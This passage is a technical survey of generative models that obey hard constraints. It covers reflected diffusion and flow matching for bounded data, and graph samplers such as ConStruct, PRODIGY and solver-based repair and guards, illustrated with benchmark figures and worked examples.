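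Neither process has a simple formula for the noisy state, so training has to simulate it step by step. Fishman and colleagues train with implicit score matching and remove the boundary integral from the loss by multiplying the network's output by a factor that falls to zero near the boundary.

Fishman and colleagues ran synthetic tests on data with two peaks and measured the maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero when two distributions match. On a two-dimensional cube, the reflected model scored 0.055 and an ordinary diffusion model 0.062, a difference within the error margins. In ten dimensions, the reflected model scored 0.313, the log-barrier model 0.330 and the ordinary model 0.081. All samples from the constrained models were valid, but so were 96.4% of the ordinary model's. Rejection sampling from the ordinary model would take 1.04 draws per valid sample on average and would probably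 fit the data much better than the constrained models. Fishman and colleagues note that their ten-dimensional data had little probability near the boundary, which favours the ordinary model, and that they took their settings from best practice for unconstrained models. On a robotics dataset, the reflected model scored 0.161 and the log-barrier model 0.247.

Metropolis rejection is simpler than either. The walk proposes an ordinary random move, checks whether the new point is valid, and stays where it is if not. A move and its reverse are equally likely, so the walk leaves the uniform distribution over the set unchanged, as a forward process requires. Because the method needs only this check, it suits irregular sets, as long as the walk can reach every part of them. Its weakness is that valid moves become rare in high dimensions. If every value of a 32 × 32 colour image moves by about 0.01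 on a scale from 0 to 1, the chance that a uniformly random image stays within range is about one in 50 billion. For a cube, the walk can avoid this problem by accepting or rejecting each pixel separately, but most sets don't split up this way.

A mirror map removes the boundaries of a convex set by stretching the set over the whole space. For the interval from 0 to 1, the map log(x/(1 − x)) sends 0.5 to 0, 0.9 to 2.2 and 0.99 to 4.6. *Mirror Diffusion Models for Constrained and Watermarked Generation* (2023) trains an ordinary diffusion model on the mapped data and applies the inverse map once at the end. The sampling steps need no extra computation, and training keeps its simple Gaussian formulas. But the map sends boundary points to infinity, so data with many values exactly at a limit, such as pure black pixels, need adjusting first.

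True mirror maps exist only for convex sets. *Neural Approximate Mirror Maps for Constrained Diffusion Models* (2024) trains networks to approximate such maps for other sets, so samples are not guaranteed to satisfy the constraint exactly. *Efficient Diffusion Models under Nonconvex Equality and Inequality constraints via Landing* (2026) also deals with non-convex sets and aims to avoid computing an exact projection at every step.

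### Reflected flow matching

Flow matching makes training much easier on a convex set, because the straight line between two valid points stays valid. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reflected Flow Matching*, start from noise inside the set, such as a uniform distribution, and train on these lines as usual. The velocity along each line has an exact formula, so training involves no bounces. The learned velocity can still carry a sample across the boundary during generation, and the sampler then reflects it. On a cube with sides from −1 to 1, one formula does this for any overshoot:

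x ← 1 − |((x + 1) mod 4) − 2|

For example, it moves 1.2 to 0.8.

Sets that aren't convex need a path designed by hand. For half of a ring, Xie and colleagues interpolate the radius and the angle instead of the coordinates, so that the path curves around the hole. Designing such a path is feasible for simple shapes but hardly feasible for the space between obstacles that a robot must avoid.

They bound the squared distance between the generated and correct distributions by the training loss times e^(1+2M), where M is an upper limit on how quickly the learned velocity changes with position. If M is 5, the factor is about 60,000, so the bound guarantees little unless the loss is tiny.

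On CIFAR-10, reflected flow matching reached an FID of 4.76 with 139 network evaluations. Lou and Ermon's model had an FID of 44.40 with 200 evaluations and 2.72 with 2,000. The advantage of reflected over plain flow matching is less clear, because published FIDs for plain flow matching range from 3.66 to 6.35, and Xie and colleagues say that FID is not very sensitive to boundary violations. The difference between the two methods is much larger under strong guidance. At a guidance weight of 15 on ImageNet, 61% of the pixel values from plain flow matching were out of range, and its images looked oversaturated.

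Reflected Schrödinger bridges reduce the number of steps in another way, by learning the forward process as well as the reverse. In *Reflected Schrödinger Bridge for Constrained Generative Modeling*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2024) look for the smallest push that carries the data to a chosen starting distribution for sampling, while both stay in a bounded set with a smooth boundary. They alternately train two networks on simulated paths. *Reflected Schrödinger Bridge Matching* (2026) describes this training as computationally demanding.

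The table compares the main methods. The last column leaves out the network evaluation, which usually takes most of the time.

| Method | Valid sets | Training | Extra work per sampling step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping | Boxes | None | Negligible |
| Reflected diffusion | Cubes and sets that map smoothly to them | New model, noise from a formula | Negligible |
| Log barrier | Inequalities, mainly convex | New model, simulated noise | Matrix square root and projection |
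| Reflected random walk | Inequalities with computable boundaries | New model, simulated noise | Distances to the faces, after each bounce |
| Metropolis rejection | Any set with a validity check | New model, simulated noise | One check |
| Mirror map | Convex sets with a known map | New model on mapped data | None, one mapping at the end |
| Reflected flow matching | Convex sets, others with a designed path | New model, straight-line paths | Reflection |

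### Statistical guarantees

Theory published in 2026 suggests that the boundary doesn't make learning harder. Holk, Strauch and Trottner (2026), in *Statistical guarantees for denoising reflected diffusion models*, prove that after training on n examples, the expected total variation distance to the data distribution is at most about

n^(−s/(2s + d))

up to logarithmic factors. Here d is the dimension and s is the smoothness of the data's density, roughly the number of derivatives it has. No method can achieve a better rate for every density of this smoothness. With d = 2 and s = 2, the exponent is −1/3, so halving the error takes eight times as many examples.

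The theorem requires s to exceed d/2, which keeps the exponent below −1/4 in any dimension. For small colour images, the density would need more than 1,536 derivatives. It must also be positive throughout the set and constant near the boundary, unlike the density of images with many pure black or white pixels.

In *Reflected diffusion models adapt to low-dimensional data* (2026), Holk, Strauch and Trottner show that if the data lie on a flat d-dimensional slice of a D-dimensional cube, the error shrinks at a rate that depends on d, not D. They measure error by the average distance probability has to move to turn the generated distribution into the true one. The rate nearly matches the best known rates for unconstrained diffusion models.

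Their proof requires the data to stay away from the cube's boundary. They point out that a user can always arrange this by shrinking the data and rescaling the samples afterwards, but this weakens the constraint. If training data between 0 and 1 are squeezed into the range 0.05 to 0.95, a sampler confined to 0 to 1 can return values from −0.06 to 1.06 after rescaling. Clipping the final samples would make them valid again but would bring back a little of the mismatch.

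### Training through the projection

Rules such as conservation laws rarely have a convenient reflected noise process. In *Constraint-Aware Flow Matching*, Christopher and colleagues leave the noise alone and change the loss. Ordinary flow matching compares the predicted clean sample x̂ with the true example x. Their loss projects the prediction before comparing it:

‖P_C(x̂) − x‖²

Suppose the two coordinates must add up to 1 and the true example is (0.7, 0.3). The predictions (0.9, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.1) are equally far from it, so the ordinary loss is 0.08 for both. Projection moves (0.9, 0.5) to the true example but leaves (0.9, 0.1) unchanged, because it is already valid. The new loss is therefore 0 for the first prediction and 0.08 for the second, so training can concentrate on the errors that projection won't remove.

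Training needs the gradient of this loss, so the projector has to be differentiable. Christopher and colleagues use a fixed number of steps of sequential quadratic programming, a solver that repeatedly replaces curved constraints with linear approximations, and backpropagate through every step. This adds a projection to every training example. Fine-tuning a pretrained network with the new loss can save time.

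They compared the result with PCFM, using the same sampler and changing only the training. The table shows squared errors, which for the equations are errors of the average generated field.

| Task | Constraint-aware training | PCFM | Uncorrected model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction–diffusion | 0.0017 | 0.0024 | 0.0416 |
| Navier–Stokes | 0.283 | 0.288 | 0.198 |
| Burgers, initial state | 0.0356 | 0.0381 | 0.0495 |
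| Burgers, boundary values | 0.0026 | 0.0018 | 0.0116 |
| Wind, average | 0.0460 | 0.0485 | 0.0505 |
| Wind, variance | 0.473 | 0.417 | 0.485 |
| Sandstone images | 0.369 | 0.500 | 0.451 |

The new training helped on five of the seven measures, most clearly on reaction–diffusion and sandstone, and brought the spread of the samples closer to the truth on all four equation tasks. But it increased the Burgers error with prescribed boundary values by 47% and worsened the variance on wind data. Christopher and colleagues suggest that the loss may discourage variation that would make projection unstable. On the wind task, the violation of the required correlation between locations fell from 0.0046 to 0.00036, so the samples still did not meet the constraint exactly.

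The Navier–Stokes row is hard to interpret. PCFM does worse here than the uncorrected model, but in the original PCFM tests its error was less than a third of the uncorrected model's. The base models or settings must differ, so it is safer to compare the two training methods with each other than to compare either with the uncorrected model.

The constraints in the equation tests used initial states and boundary values absent from training, so the network doesn't need retraining for each new value. But the new loss applies one projection to states on the ordinary training lines, while the sampler makes many projections and its later states depend on earlier corrections. Part of the mismatch between training and sampling therefore remains.

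Liang and colleagues train by running the whole sampler, which took 50 steps in their tests. They freeze the pretrained network and train small additions to it. At every step, the frozen network predicts the clean sample, and how that prediction violates the constraint gives a direction for the correction. A second small network chooses the strength of the correction from the current state and noise level, and by design this strength grows as the noise falls. They then backpropagate the finished sample's violation through all 50 steps. They also add the ordinary denoising loss and rescale the violation loss to the same size, so that the training signal doesn't fade as violations become rare.

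The method needs a differentiable measure of violation but no projector. On the bouncing balls, the share of boundary violations fell from 6.01% to 0.01%. The largest error in kinetic energy rose by half, which was far less than it rose with guidance.

In road traffic prediction, the off-road rate fell from 9.03% to 0.30%, and collisions fell from 0.42% to zero. The best of six predicted paths was about as close to the real one as before. However, the spread of the six endpoints shrank by about 30%, as it did with the other guidance methods. Some of the lost spread may have come from off-road paths, but the measure doesn't separate them from valid alternatives.

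Liang and colleagues also state that their corrected score is the score of the model's density multiplied by a penalty for violations, and that this penalized density approaches the constrained distribution as the noise vanishes. The first claim is only approximately true, because their correction ignores how the denoiser's prediction and the learned strength change with the state, which the exact gradient of the penalty would include.

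## Graphs: adding edges one at a time and refusing the invalid ones

Deleting edges from a graph never breaks a rule such as "no cycles". In *Generative Modelling of Structurally Constrained Graphs*, Madeira, Vignac and colleagues (2024) use this fact to build ConStruct, a diffusion model whose noise only deletes edges. Its sampler starts from a graph with no edges, adds edges over many steps, and rejects any edge that would break the rule. Reflected diffusion, which bounces pixels off a boundary, doesn't work for graph edges.

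### Rules that survive the deletion of edges

A property is edge-deletion invariant if a graph that has it keeps it after losing any of its edges. Examples include having no cycles, having no triangles, having a limited number of edges at each node, and planarity, which means that the graph can be drawn on flat paper without any edges crossing. Such constraints are common in practice. Road networks and chip layouts are often planar, evolutionary trees have no cycles, and a hospital may limit each healthcare worker's contacts to slow the spread of infection. Connectivity is not edge-deletion invariant, because removing one edge can split a graph in two. Neither is a requirement of at least three cycles or exactly 20 edges.

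If a graph breaks an edge-deletion invariant rule, adding edges to it can't fix the violation. The sampler only adds edges, so an edge it has rejected can never become valid. The sampler can always stop adding edges and return the valid graph it has, so it never reaches a dead end.

### Deleting edges and adding them back

The forward process has T steps, typically about 1,000. At each step it deletes each remaining edge with some probability, and a deleted edge never returns. The schedule removes edges at a steady rate on average, leaving half at the midpoint and none at the end. Node labels, such as atom types, change at random to other labels, with common labels more likely. Every noisy version of a valid training graph is valid, so the network trains only on valid graphs. It learns to predict whether each pair of nodes has an edge in the clean graph. An earlier model, *GraphGUIDE* (2023),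 switches edges on and off in a similar way and lets the user add or prune edges by hand during sampling.

The reverse process depends on how likely a missing edge is to come back at each step. With a steady deletion rate, an edge that has disappeared by step t is equally likely to have disappeared at any of the steps 1 to t, so the chance that it disappeared exactly at step t is 1/t. If the network gives a pair of nodes probability p of having an edge in the finished graph, the sampler proposes that edge with probability p/t. At t = 1,000, it proposes an edge with p = 1 only once in a thousand runs on average. At the last step, t = 1, the probability is p.

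The sampler draws these proposals independently, so two edges that are each plausible can together close a cycle. The projector prevents this:

1. Start with the graph from the previous step, which is valid.
2. Pick one of the newly proposed edges at random.
3. Insert it if the graph still obeys the rule, and discard it otherwise.
4. Repeat until no proposed edges are left.

Suppose a graph has four nodes, A to D, and must not contain a cycle. Its current edges are AB and BC, and the network proposes AC, CD and AD. The projector always rejects AC, because it would close the triangle ABC. It can add either CD or AD but not both, because together they would close the cycle A–B–C–D. It keeps whichever of the two it tries first, so if the order is uniformly random, each is kept with probability one half.

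This procedure changes the relative probabilities that the model gives to valid steps. Suppose the network independently proposes CD and AD with probability 0.5 each and never proposes AC. Four outcomes are then equally likely: no new edge, CD alone, AD alone, or both. Redrawing the step until it is valid would make the first three equally likely, at 33% each. The projector instead replaces the invalid outcome, both edges, with one of the single edges, so D stays isolated in only 25% of cases and gets each edge in 37.5%. This repair favours graphs with more edges. It also makes whether one edge is added depend on the others, so the model no longer has a tractable ELBO.

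### How close the result is to a projection

The graph edit distance is the number of edges changed, regardless of how the nodes are numbered. Finding the fewest edge deletions that make a graph planar is NP-hard, so exact projection is as impractical for planarity as for directed cycles.

Madeira and colleagues use the previous graph as a reference. Because that graph is valid, the projector only has to check whether each new edge keeps it valid, rather than work out how to repair an invalid graph. Each step usually proposes few new edges. The planar graphs in their tests have 178 edges on average, so a sampler with 1,000 steps adds about one edge every six steps. When there is only one candidate edge, accepting or refusing it gives the nearest valid graph that contains the previous one.

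Even with the reference graph, finding the largest valid subset of the proposed edges is still NP-hard in general, because the graph is empty at the start and the network could propose all its edges at once. The projector is fast because it stops once it can't add any more of the proposed edges, even if a different order would have kept more.

The main theorem describes what this procedure can reach. Write Gₜ for the previous graph and Ĝ for the graph with all the proposed edges added. Consider the problem

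minimise GED(Ĝ, G) over all valid graphs G that contain Gₜ

where GED is the graph edit distance. Madeira and colleagues prove that the projector can return every optimal solution of this problem. If Ĝ is invalid, adding edges to it can't make it valid, and deleting an edge of Gₜ would only force the sampler to put it back. The shortest route to a valid graph therefore deletes only new edges. An optimal solution is Gₜ plus the largest possible set of candidates, and the projector finds it if it happens to try those candidates first.

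For acyclicity, they prove the stronger result that adding the edges in any order gives an optimal solution. An edge is accepted if it joins two separate pieces of the graph and refused if its two nodes are already in the same piece. The number of accepted edges is therefore the number of pieces in the previous graph Gₜ minus the number in the proposed graph Ĝ, whatever the order. In the four-node example, Gₜ has two pieces, {A, B, C} and {D}, and Ĝ has one, so exactly one edge is accepted.

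The stronger result fails for planarity, because one edge can block several others. In a wheel, for example, a hub is joined to six nodes that form a ring, numbered 1 to 6. The spokes fill the inside of the ring, so any edge between two ring nodes that aren't neighbours has to run outside it. If the projector tries the edge 1–4 first, that edge separates 2 from 6 and 3 from 5, so the projector has to refuse 2–6 and 3–5. If it tries 2–6 and 3–5 first, it keeps both and refuses only 1–4. Madeira and colleagues give similar counterexamples for a limit on the edges at each node and for lobsters, which are trees in which every node is at most two edges away from a central path. In each case the output is still valid, but it may be farther from the proposed graph than necessary.

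### Making the checks fast

ConStruct stores each refused edge in a table and skips it from then on, since a refused edge can never become valid. Without any shortcuts, the projector would check the whole graph each time the network proposes an edge, even one it has already refused. With the table, each pair of nodes needs at most one check in the entire run, however many steps the sampler takes, so a 64-node graph needs at most 2,016 checks.

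Each check can also reuse earlier work. To keep a graph acyclic, the program records which connected component each node belongs to. A new edge closes a cycle exactly when both its ends are in the same component, so the program only compares two entries, then merges the two components if it accepts the edge. To limit the number of edges at each node, it only needs a count for each end of the new edge. A full planarity test takes time proportional to the number of nodes, but the best incremental test takes nearly constant time per edge on average. No fast incremental check covers every edge-deletion invariant rule, so each new rule needs its own.

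Madeira and colleagues timed the sampler on 100 trees. The unconstrained model took 266 seconds. ConStruct took 349 seconds without the two shortcuts and 290 seconds with them, so the shortcuts reduced the overhead from 31% to 9%. *Graph Guided Diffusion* (Tenorio, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2025) describes ConStruct as computationally demanding because it is combinatorial and uses discrete diffusion. Judging by the timings, the network seems to account for most of the running time and the checks for little of it, at least for rules as simple as acyclicity.

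### Results on synthetic graphs

Madeira and colleagues used small training sets of 128 planar graphs and 128 trees, all with 64 nodes, and 64 lobsters with 11 to 99 nodes. Their baseline, DiGress+, is an unconstrained diffusion model with the same type of network. Its noise can add edges as well as delete them. A generated graph counts as valid only if it is also connected, which ConStruct doesn't enforce.

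The table shows the share of valid graphs and the ratio, which compares statistics such as node degrees and clustering with those of test graphs. A ratio of 1 means the generated graphs are as close to the test graphs as the training graphs are.

| | Planar, valid | Planar, ratio | Trees, valid | Trees, ratio | Lobsters, valid | Lobsters, ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiGress+ | 76.4% | 3.6 | 91.6% | 1.3 | 79.0% | 1.8 |
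| DiGress+, deletion-only noise | 42.4% | 2.4 | 72.8% | 2.3 | – | – |
| DiGress+, invalid graphs rejected | 100% | 2.6 | 100% | 1.4 | 100% | 2.1 |
| DiGress+, one final projection | 100% | 1.6 | 94.0% | 1.3 | 77.8% | 2.0 |
| ConStruct | 100% | 1.1 | 83.0% | 1.9 | 86.8% | 1.3 |
| ConStruct, likeliest edges first | 100% | 1.3 | 83.2% | 1.9 | 87.0% | 1.2 |

ConStruct did best on planar graphs. All its samples were valid, and their statistics nearly matched those of the training graphs. The second row isolates the projector's effect, because that model has the same noise as ConStruct but no projector. Only 42.4% of its graphs were planar, and their ratio was worse. Connectivity was not a problem here because the training graphs have nearly 186 edges, the maximum for a planar graph with 64 nodes, so a generated graph that lacks a few edges is unlikely to be disconnected.

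On trees, ConStruct did worse than the unconstrained model, DiGress+. None of ConStruct's graphs contained a cycle, but 17% were disconnected. A tree with 64 nodes needs exactly 63 edges, and a single missing edge splits it. The projector could add little, since 97.0% of the graphs from DiGress+ already had no cycles. Madeira and colleagues attribute the worse result to the deletion-only noise, which reduced validity from 91.6% to 72.8% when they used it without the projector. Adding the projector recovered about half of that drop. They had not tuned the noise schedule for this task, so a better one might narrow the gap.

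Rejection is the better choice on trees, taking 2.9 seconds per valid tree with DiGress+ compared with 3.5 seconds for ConStruct (sampling time divided by the share of valid graphs). On lobsters, rejection gave a larger share of graphs that were valid, unique and absent from the training set (93.6%, compared with 83.2% for ConStruct), but ConStruct's graphs had a better ratio.

Projecting the finished graph once made all the planar graphs valid, but the ratio was 1.6 instead of 1.1. As with images, the network had no steps left to adapt to the correction. On trees, this single projection gave 94.0% valid graphs, more than ConStruct, because it kept the noise that suits trees better. Madeira and colleagues point out that the projector is optimal for acyclicity.

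Inserting the most likely edges first, or drawing the order at random with more likely edges favoured, gave results that didn't differ measurably from those of a uniformly random order. This is expected if most steps have at most one new edge, because the order then doesn't matter. The theorem about reaching the nearest graph doesn't cover always inserting the most likely edge first, because that fixes the order and may never try the best one.

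Newer flow-matching models have caught up on validity without a projector. *DeFoG* (2024) reached 99.5% on planar graphs and 96.5% on trees. *H-GLow* (2026), which concentrates its steps where the graph is still likely to change, reached 100% on both in 200 steps. Its ratio on planar graphs was 2.4, worse than ConStruct's 1.1, although the evaluations used different numbers of samples. With evenly spaced time steps, all of *H-GLow*'s planar graphs were still valid, but the ratio rose to 49. The 100% comes from 200 generated graphs per dataset, which makes it hard to rule out a true failure rate of 1%, whereas ConStruct can't return a non-planar graph whatever its network has learned.

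### Tissue and molecules

The projector helped most on graphs of cells in breast cancer tissue. Each node is a cell of one of nine types, and edges join neighbouring cells. Madeira and colleagues built the edges by Delaunay triangulation, a standard way of linking nearby points that always gives a planar graph. They then removed edges longer than 25 micrometres. To study tertiary lymphoid structures, they selected regions around B cells, a type of immune cell. These structures are clusters of B cells surrounded by T cells, and earlier research links them to longer disease-free survival. There were two datasets with 128 training graphs each, one with a high content of these structures and one with a low content.

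DiGress+ did badly here, probably because the network also had to learn from few examples how edges depend on cell types. Only 19.8% of its low-content graphs and 8.4% of its high-content graphs were planar, while all of ConStruct's were. On the low-content data, 18.6% of DiGress+ graphs and 96.2% of ConStruct graphs were planar, connected and had the right content of lymphoid structures. On the high-content data, the shares were 6.6% and 88.0%. Madeira and colleagues estimate that ConStruct generates valid high-content graphs about 12 times as efficiently as DiGress+ with rejection.

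The graphs' statistics improved less. The ratio fell from 4.9 to 4.4 on the low-content data and from 10.5 to 6.4 on the high-content data, so the generated graphs were still much farther from the test graphs than the training graphs were. Madeira and colleagues also measured how B and T cells were arranged around each other. On the high-content data, the real training graphs scored worse on this measure than ConStruct's graphs did, so it can't show whether the generated arrangements are realistic. The graphs have at most 81 cells, while a whole tissue slide has a thousand to ten thousand times as many, so Madeira and colleagues expect no direct clinical use yet.

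Enforcing planarity didn't help with molecules. Atoms form few bonds, so molecules are almost always planar, and DiGress+ already produced planar graphs in 99.7% to 100% of cases on three standard datasets. ConStruct raised this to 100% but reduced the share of chemically valid molecules from 87.5% to 84.1% on one dataset and from 84.7% to 81.9% on another. On all three datasets, its molecules were also less similar to real ones. Because the planarity rule excluded almost nothing, the projector's benefit was smaller than the harm from changing the noise process.

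Madeira and colleagues trained two models on a full dataset of small molecules, including those with rings, then used them to generate molecules without rings. Both models used deletion-only noise and the projector during sampling, but only one had also trained with that noise. Neither model produced any rings. The model trained with deletion-only noise produced chemically valid molecules 99.8% of the time, compared with 81.3% for the other. The other model did worse because of the same mismatch between training and sampling that affects clipped image models.

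### Projecting a graph as if it were continuous

*Diffuse, Sample, Project* (Sharma, Kumar and Trivedi, 2024) proposes PRODIGY, a method that works with pretrained models and needs no special noise. PRODIGY treats the adjacency matrix as a table of numbers between 0 and 1 and projects the table after each step, much as PDM projects an image. To enforce a limit on the number of edges, the projection subtracts the same amount from every entry and clips the results to the range 0 to 1. A simple search finds the amount that brings the total down to the limit. There are similar formulas for the number of triangles, the number of edges at each node, the number of atoms of each type and the weight of a molecule.

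Sharma and colleagues found that a full projection can push the sample into regions where the network is unreliable, so PRODIGY moves only part of the way:

G ← (1 − γ)·Ĝ + γ·P_C(Ĝ)

In one version, γ = exp(−β·d), where d is the distance to the valid set. The user chooses β to balance satisfying the rule against staying close to the learned distribution. With β = 1 and d = 2, the sampler moves 14% of the way.

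PRODIGY doesn't guarantee valid graphs, because a partial step can stop short of the valid set and because rounding the table to zeros and ones to get a graph can break the constraint. Suppose a graph with four nodes may have at most three edges, and the six possible edges have the values 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0. These add up to 3, so the table satisfies the constraint, but rounding gives five edges.

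Sharma and colleagues tested PRODIGY with three continuous diffusion models, three datasets and three rules, setting each limit so that only 10% of the test graphs met it. The share of PRODIGY's graphs that satisfied the rule ranged from 25% to 100%. On one dataset, PRODIGY raised the share that met a limit on edges from 30% to 100% for one model, but for another model it brought no improvement on two of the rules. The projection was fast on some datasets, but on enzyme graphs with a limit on the number of edges, it raised the time per step from 0.07 to 0.41 seconds.

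The rule also has to describe what the user wants. Sharma and colleagues constrained the dipole moment of three-dimensional molecules, a measure of how electric charge is distributed, using a simple estimate of it. Every molecule met the rule according to the estimate, but the estimate was off by 1.15 on average. Models trained for this property had similar errors, of about 1.1. Tenorio and colleagues later tried to generate star graphs, in which one central node is joined to all the others. PRODIGY has no projection for this shape, so they had it exclude triangles, which no star contains. Every graph it returned had a single node, which technically counts as a star but is useless. Tenorio and colleagues' own guidance methods produced stars with more than one node about half the time, compared with 23% for the unconstrained model.

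PRODIGY works with an existing model and handles numerical limits, including limits on atoms, but it has no projection formula for planarity or acyclicity. ConStruct enforces both exactly, but to work well it needs a network trained with noise that only deletes edges.

### Rules that refusing edges can't enforce

Some rules depend on both nodes and edges. For example, a carbon atom forms at most four bonds and a neutral oxygen atom usually two. If the atom types are fixed, such a limit is edge-deletion invariant. But ConStruct changes atom types during sampling and its projector checks only the edges, so a carbon atom with four bonds can become an oxygen atom with four bonds. Madeira and colleagues leave these joint rules to future work, noting that models that build a molecule one atom at a time handle them more easily.

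Other rules, such as a minimum number of cycles, survive adding edges but not deleting them. For these rules, Madeira and colleagues suggest reversing the process. The noise would add edges until every pair of nodes is joined, and the sampler would remove edges, refusing any removal that breaks the rule. A reversed sampler could keep a graph connected but couldn't also enforce acyclicity, so it couldn't guarantee that the graph is a tree.

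Adding or deleting an edge can break an exact target, such as a fixed number of cycles. In *Exact Topological Compliance*, Ji, Roy and Garg (2026) prove that for one family of exact targets, any method that builds the graph through local choices must either give up some variety or risk reaching a state it can't complete. They therefore give the whole graph to a constraint solver. *Hard-Constrained Graph Generation with Discrete-Projection Diffusion* uses a solver as the projector inside a diffusion model.

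## Graph rules that need a solver or a look-ahead

ConStruct's projector can reject edges that the network proposes, but it can't add others. It therefore can't enforce rules that are met only once enough edges are present, such as connectivity, minimum counts and reachability (a route from one node to another, perhaps avoiding certain nodes).

To guarantee that its graphs obey such rules, a sampler needs a certifier, a procedure that returns either a graph that obeys every rule or no graph. A certifier can repair an invalid graph, look ahead before each decision to avoid creating one, or keep sampling graphs until it finds a valid one.

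### Repairing a graph with a logic solver

NSPSG, the sampler proposed in *Hard-Constrained Graph Generation with Discrete-Projection Diffusion* (2026), uses a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver as its projector. An SMT solver takes a list of logical and arithmetic conditions and tries to find values that satisfy them all or prove that none exist. It may run out of time before doing either, because the search can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

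*FloorSight* (Singh, Divriotis and Vazirgiannis, 2026) encodes this kind of repair for room graphs, which record how the rooms of a home connect. Each pair of rooms has one of five states: no shared wall, a plain wall, a wall with a door, a wall with an open passage, or a wall with both. The solver has a true-or-false variable for every pair and state, and exactly one variable per pair must be true. A home with 10 rooms has 45 pairs and 225 variables. The rules are hard conditions, and each pair also has a soft condition that is met if the pair keeps the state that the network drew. The solver satisfies all the hard conditions and as many soft ones as it can, so it changes the fewest possible pairs.

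Connectivity is awkward to encode in full because it requires a link across every possible division of the rooms into two groups, and 10 rooms have 511 such divisions. The program therefore starts without this rule. If the solver returns a graph that cuts off a bedroom and its bathroom from the other rooms, for example, the program adds the condition that at least one opening must join those two rooms to the rest, then runs the solver again. With a limit of three seconds per graph, the solver timed out on 0.01% to 0.42% of draws.

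NSPSG reaches 99% to 100% validity across several kinds of rules and datasets. On one complex nonlinear rule, it reaches 99%, an improvement of up to 43% over earlier methods. To save time, NSPSG can also use a neural projector, a network trained to imitate the solver's decisions. The network doesn't guarantee valid graphs, and Singh and colleagues note that it needs separate training for each rule. A user can restore the guarantee by checking every graph the network returns and sending the failures to the solver.

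*Constrained Goal-directed Planar Graph Generation with Grammar-based Reinforcement Learning* (Hochuli, Miele and colleagues, 2026) uses a learned projection in a similar way. The system draws planar graphs piece by piece, and a network shifts the proposed lengths and angles towards values that avoid crossing edges. The shift is approximate, so the system also blocks any action that would break a rule.

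### Met, open and dead requirements

Repair acts on a graph that is already complete, while a guard checks each decision as the graph is built and blocks any that would leave no valid completion. For an arbitrary rule, an exact guard might have to examine every way of finishing the graph. With 20 undecided pairs and five possible states for each, there are about 95 trillion ways.

For many rules, two completions are enough. Singh and colleagues call a requirement monotone up if adding walls, doors or passages never breaks it. Connectivity, reachability and minimum counts are monotone up. Bans, maximum counts and planarity are monotone down, because adding structure never helps to satisfy them. (An exact count combines a minimum and a maximum.) Given a partly decided graph, the sparsest completion gives every undecided pair no wall, and the densest gives every undecided pair as much structure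 as its state allows. A monotone-up requirement then has one of three statuses:

- met, if it holds in the sparsest completion
- dead, if it fails in the densest completion
- open, otherwise

Every completion contains the sparsest one and is contained in the densest one. So if adding structure never breaks a requirement, the requirement holds in every completion if it holds in the sparsest, and fails in every completion if it fails in the densest. For a monotone-down requirement, which removing structure never breaks, the two completions swap roles.

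So "met" means the requirement holds however the sampler finishes the graph, and "dead" means no completion can satisfy it. An "open" requirement can still be satisfied, because the densest completion satisfies it. Singh and colleagues also enumerated every completion of 160 small partial graphs, and all 8,640 comparisons agreed with the theorem.

Two open requirements can be impossible to satisfy together, even though each holds in some completion of the graph. Suppose a home has a hall, a kitchen, a bedroom and a bathroom. The hall and kitchen already share a door, and the only undecided pairs are hall–bedroom and bedroom–bathroom. Connectivity is open, because adding both doors would connect all four rooms. A rule that the bedroom may have at most one door is also open, because it has none so far. But connectivity needs both doors, which would give the bedroom two.

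Such a conflict cannot arise when all the rules are monotone in the same direction. If none of them is dead, the densest completion satisfies them all when they are monotone up, and the sparsest does when they are monotone down. ConStruct never reaches a dead end because it enforces only monotone-down rules.

The guard decides the pairs one at a time. For each pair, it removes every state that would make a requirement dead and draws from the remaining states in proportion to the network's probabilities. If no state remains, it abstains and returns no graph. Once every pair is decided, the sparsest and densest completions are the same graph, so a requirement that isn't dead must be met. In the four-room example, the guard has to put a door between the hall and the bedroom. At the bedroom–bathroom pair, adding a door would break the limit and leaving it out would cut off the bathroom, so the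 guard abstains.

Ji and colleagues show how a similar dead end arises with exact targets. They build graphs to match a persistence diagram, which records when components merge and cycles appear as a graph grows in a fixed order. If one stage requires six nodes in two components with one cycle, the builder can use either a triangle and a separate three-node path, or a square and a separate edge. If the next stage requires two more cycles without joining the components, the square can gain them by adding its two diagonals. The triangle and path can gain only one, by closing the path, so a builder that chose them has to start again.

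### How each certifier changes the distribution

The filter draws from the network until a graph passes every check. This is rejection sampling, so it preserves the network's distribution over valid graphs, while repair and the guard do not. Suppose the network gives a bathroom a door only to the hall with probability 89%, only to the bedroom with probability 10%, and to both with probability 1%, and the user requires a door to the bedroom. Among valid plans, 91% should have only the bedroom door and 9% should have both. Filtering reproduces these shares with an average of nine draws per plan.

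Repair adds the missing bedroom door to every plan that has only a hall door, because this takes one change, while moving the door takes two. Both doors then appear in 90% of plans. The guard's result depends on the order of decisions. If it decides the hall door first, it includes one 90% of the time and then has to add the bedroom door, which gives the same result as repair. If it decides the bedroom door first, the network's prediction for the hall door takes that decision into account, and the distribution is correct. With a random order, about half of the plans have both doors.

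Singh and colleagues found this pattern in experiments. They define bias as the average number of extra connections (pairs of rooms that share a door or passage) per plan, compared with valid plans drawn by rejection sampling from the same network. For a network given the user's requests as input, the bias was 0.74 with repair and 0.52 with the guard. Weighting each guarded plan can correct nearly all of the guard's bias.

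### Giving the status to the network

Telling the network the status of each requirement reduces the corrections that any certifier has to make. In the bathroom example, a network that receives the information that the bedroom door is still missing, and that only one pair can still provide it, can make the hall door less likely in advance. FloorSight computes the status after each of its 16 sampling steps. It marks every requirement as met, dead or neither and lists the states that each undecided pair can still take. (This list is a quick approximation that sometimes includes a state it should exclude. The guard uses the exact list.)

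Training needs only real floorplans. The program takes a plan, lists requests that the plan satisfies, hides some of the pairs, and trains the network to predict them from the rest of the plan, the requests and their status. No request is ever dead during training, because the real plan satisfies them all.

A standard graph network can't work out the status for itself. Singh and colleagues prove this with two partial graphs of ten rooms. In both, every room belongs to three undecided pairs, and all other pairs have no wall. In one graph, one undecided pair is the only possible link between two halves of the home, while in the other no pair is essential. A network that gathers information from neighbouring rooms computes the same values for every room in both graphs, so it assigns every undecided pair the same probabilities.

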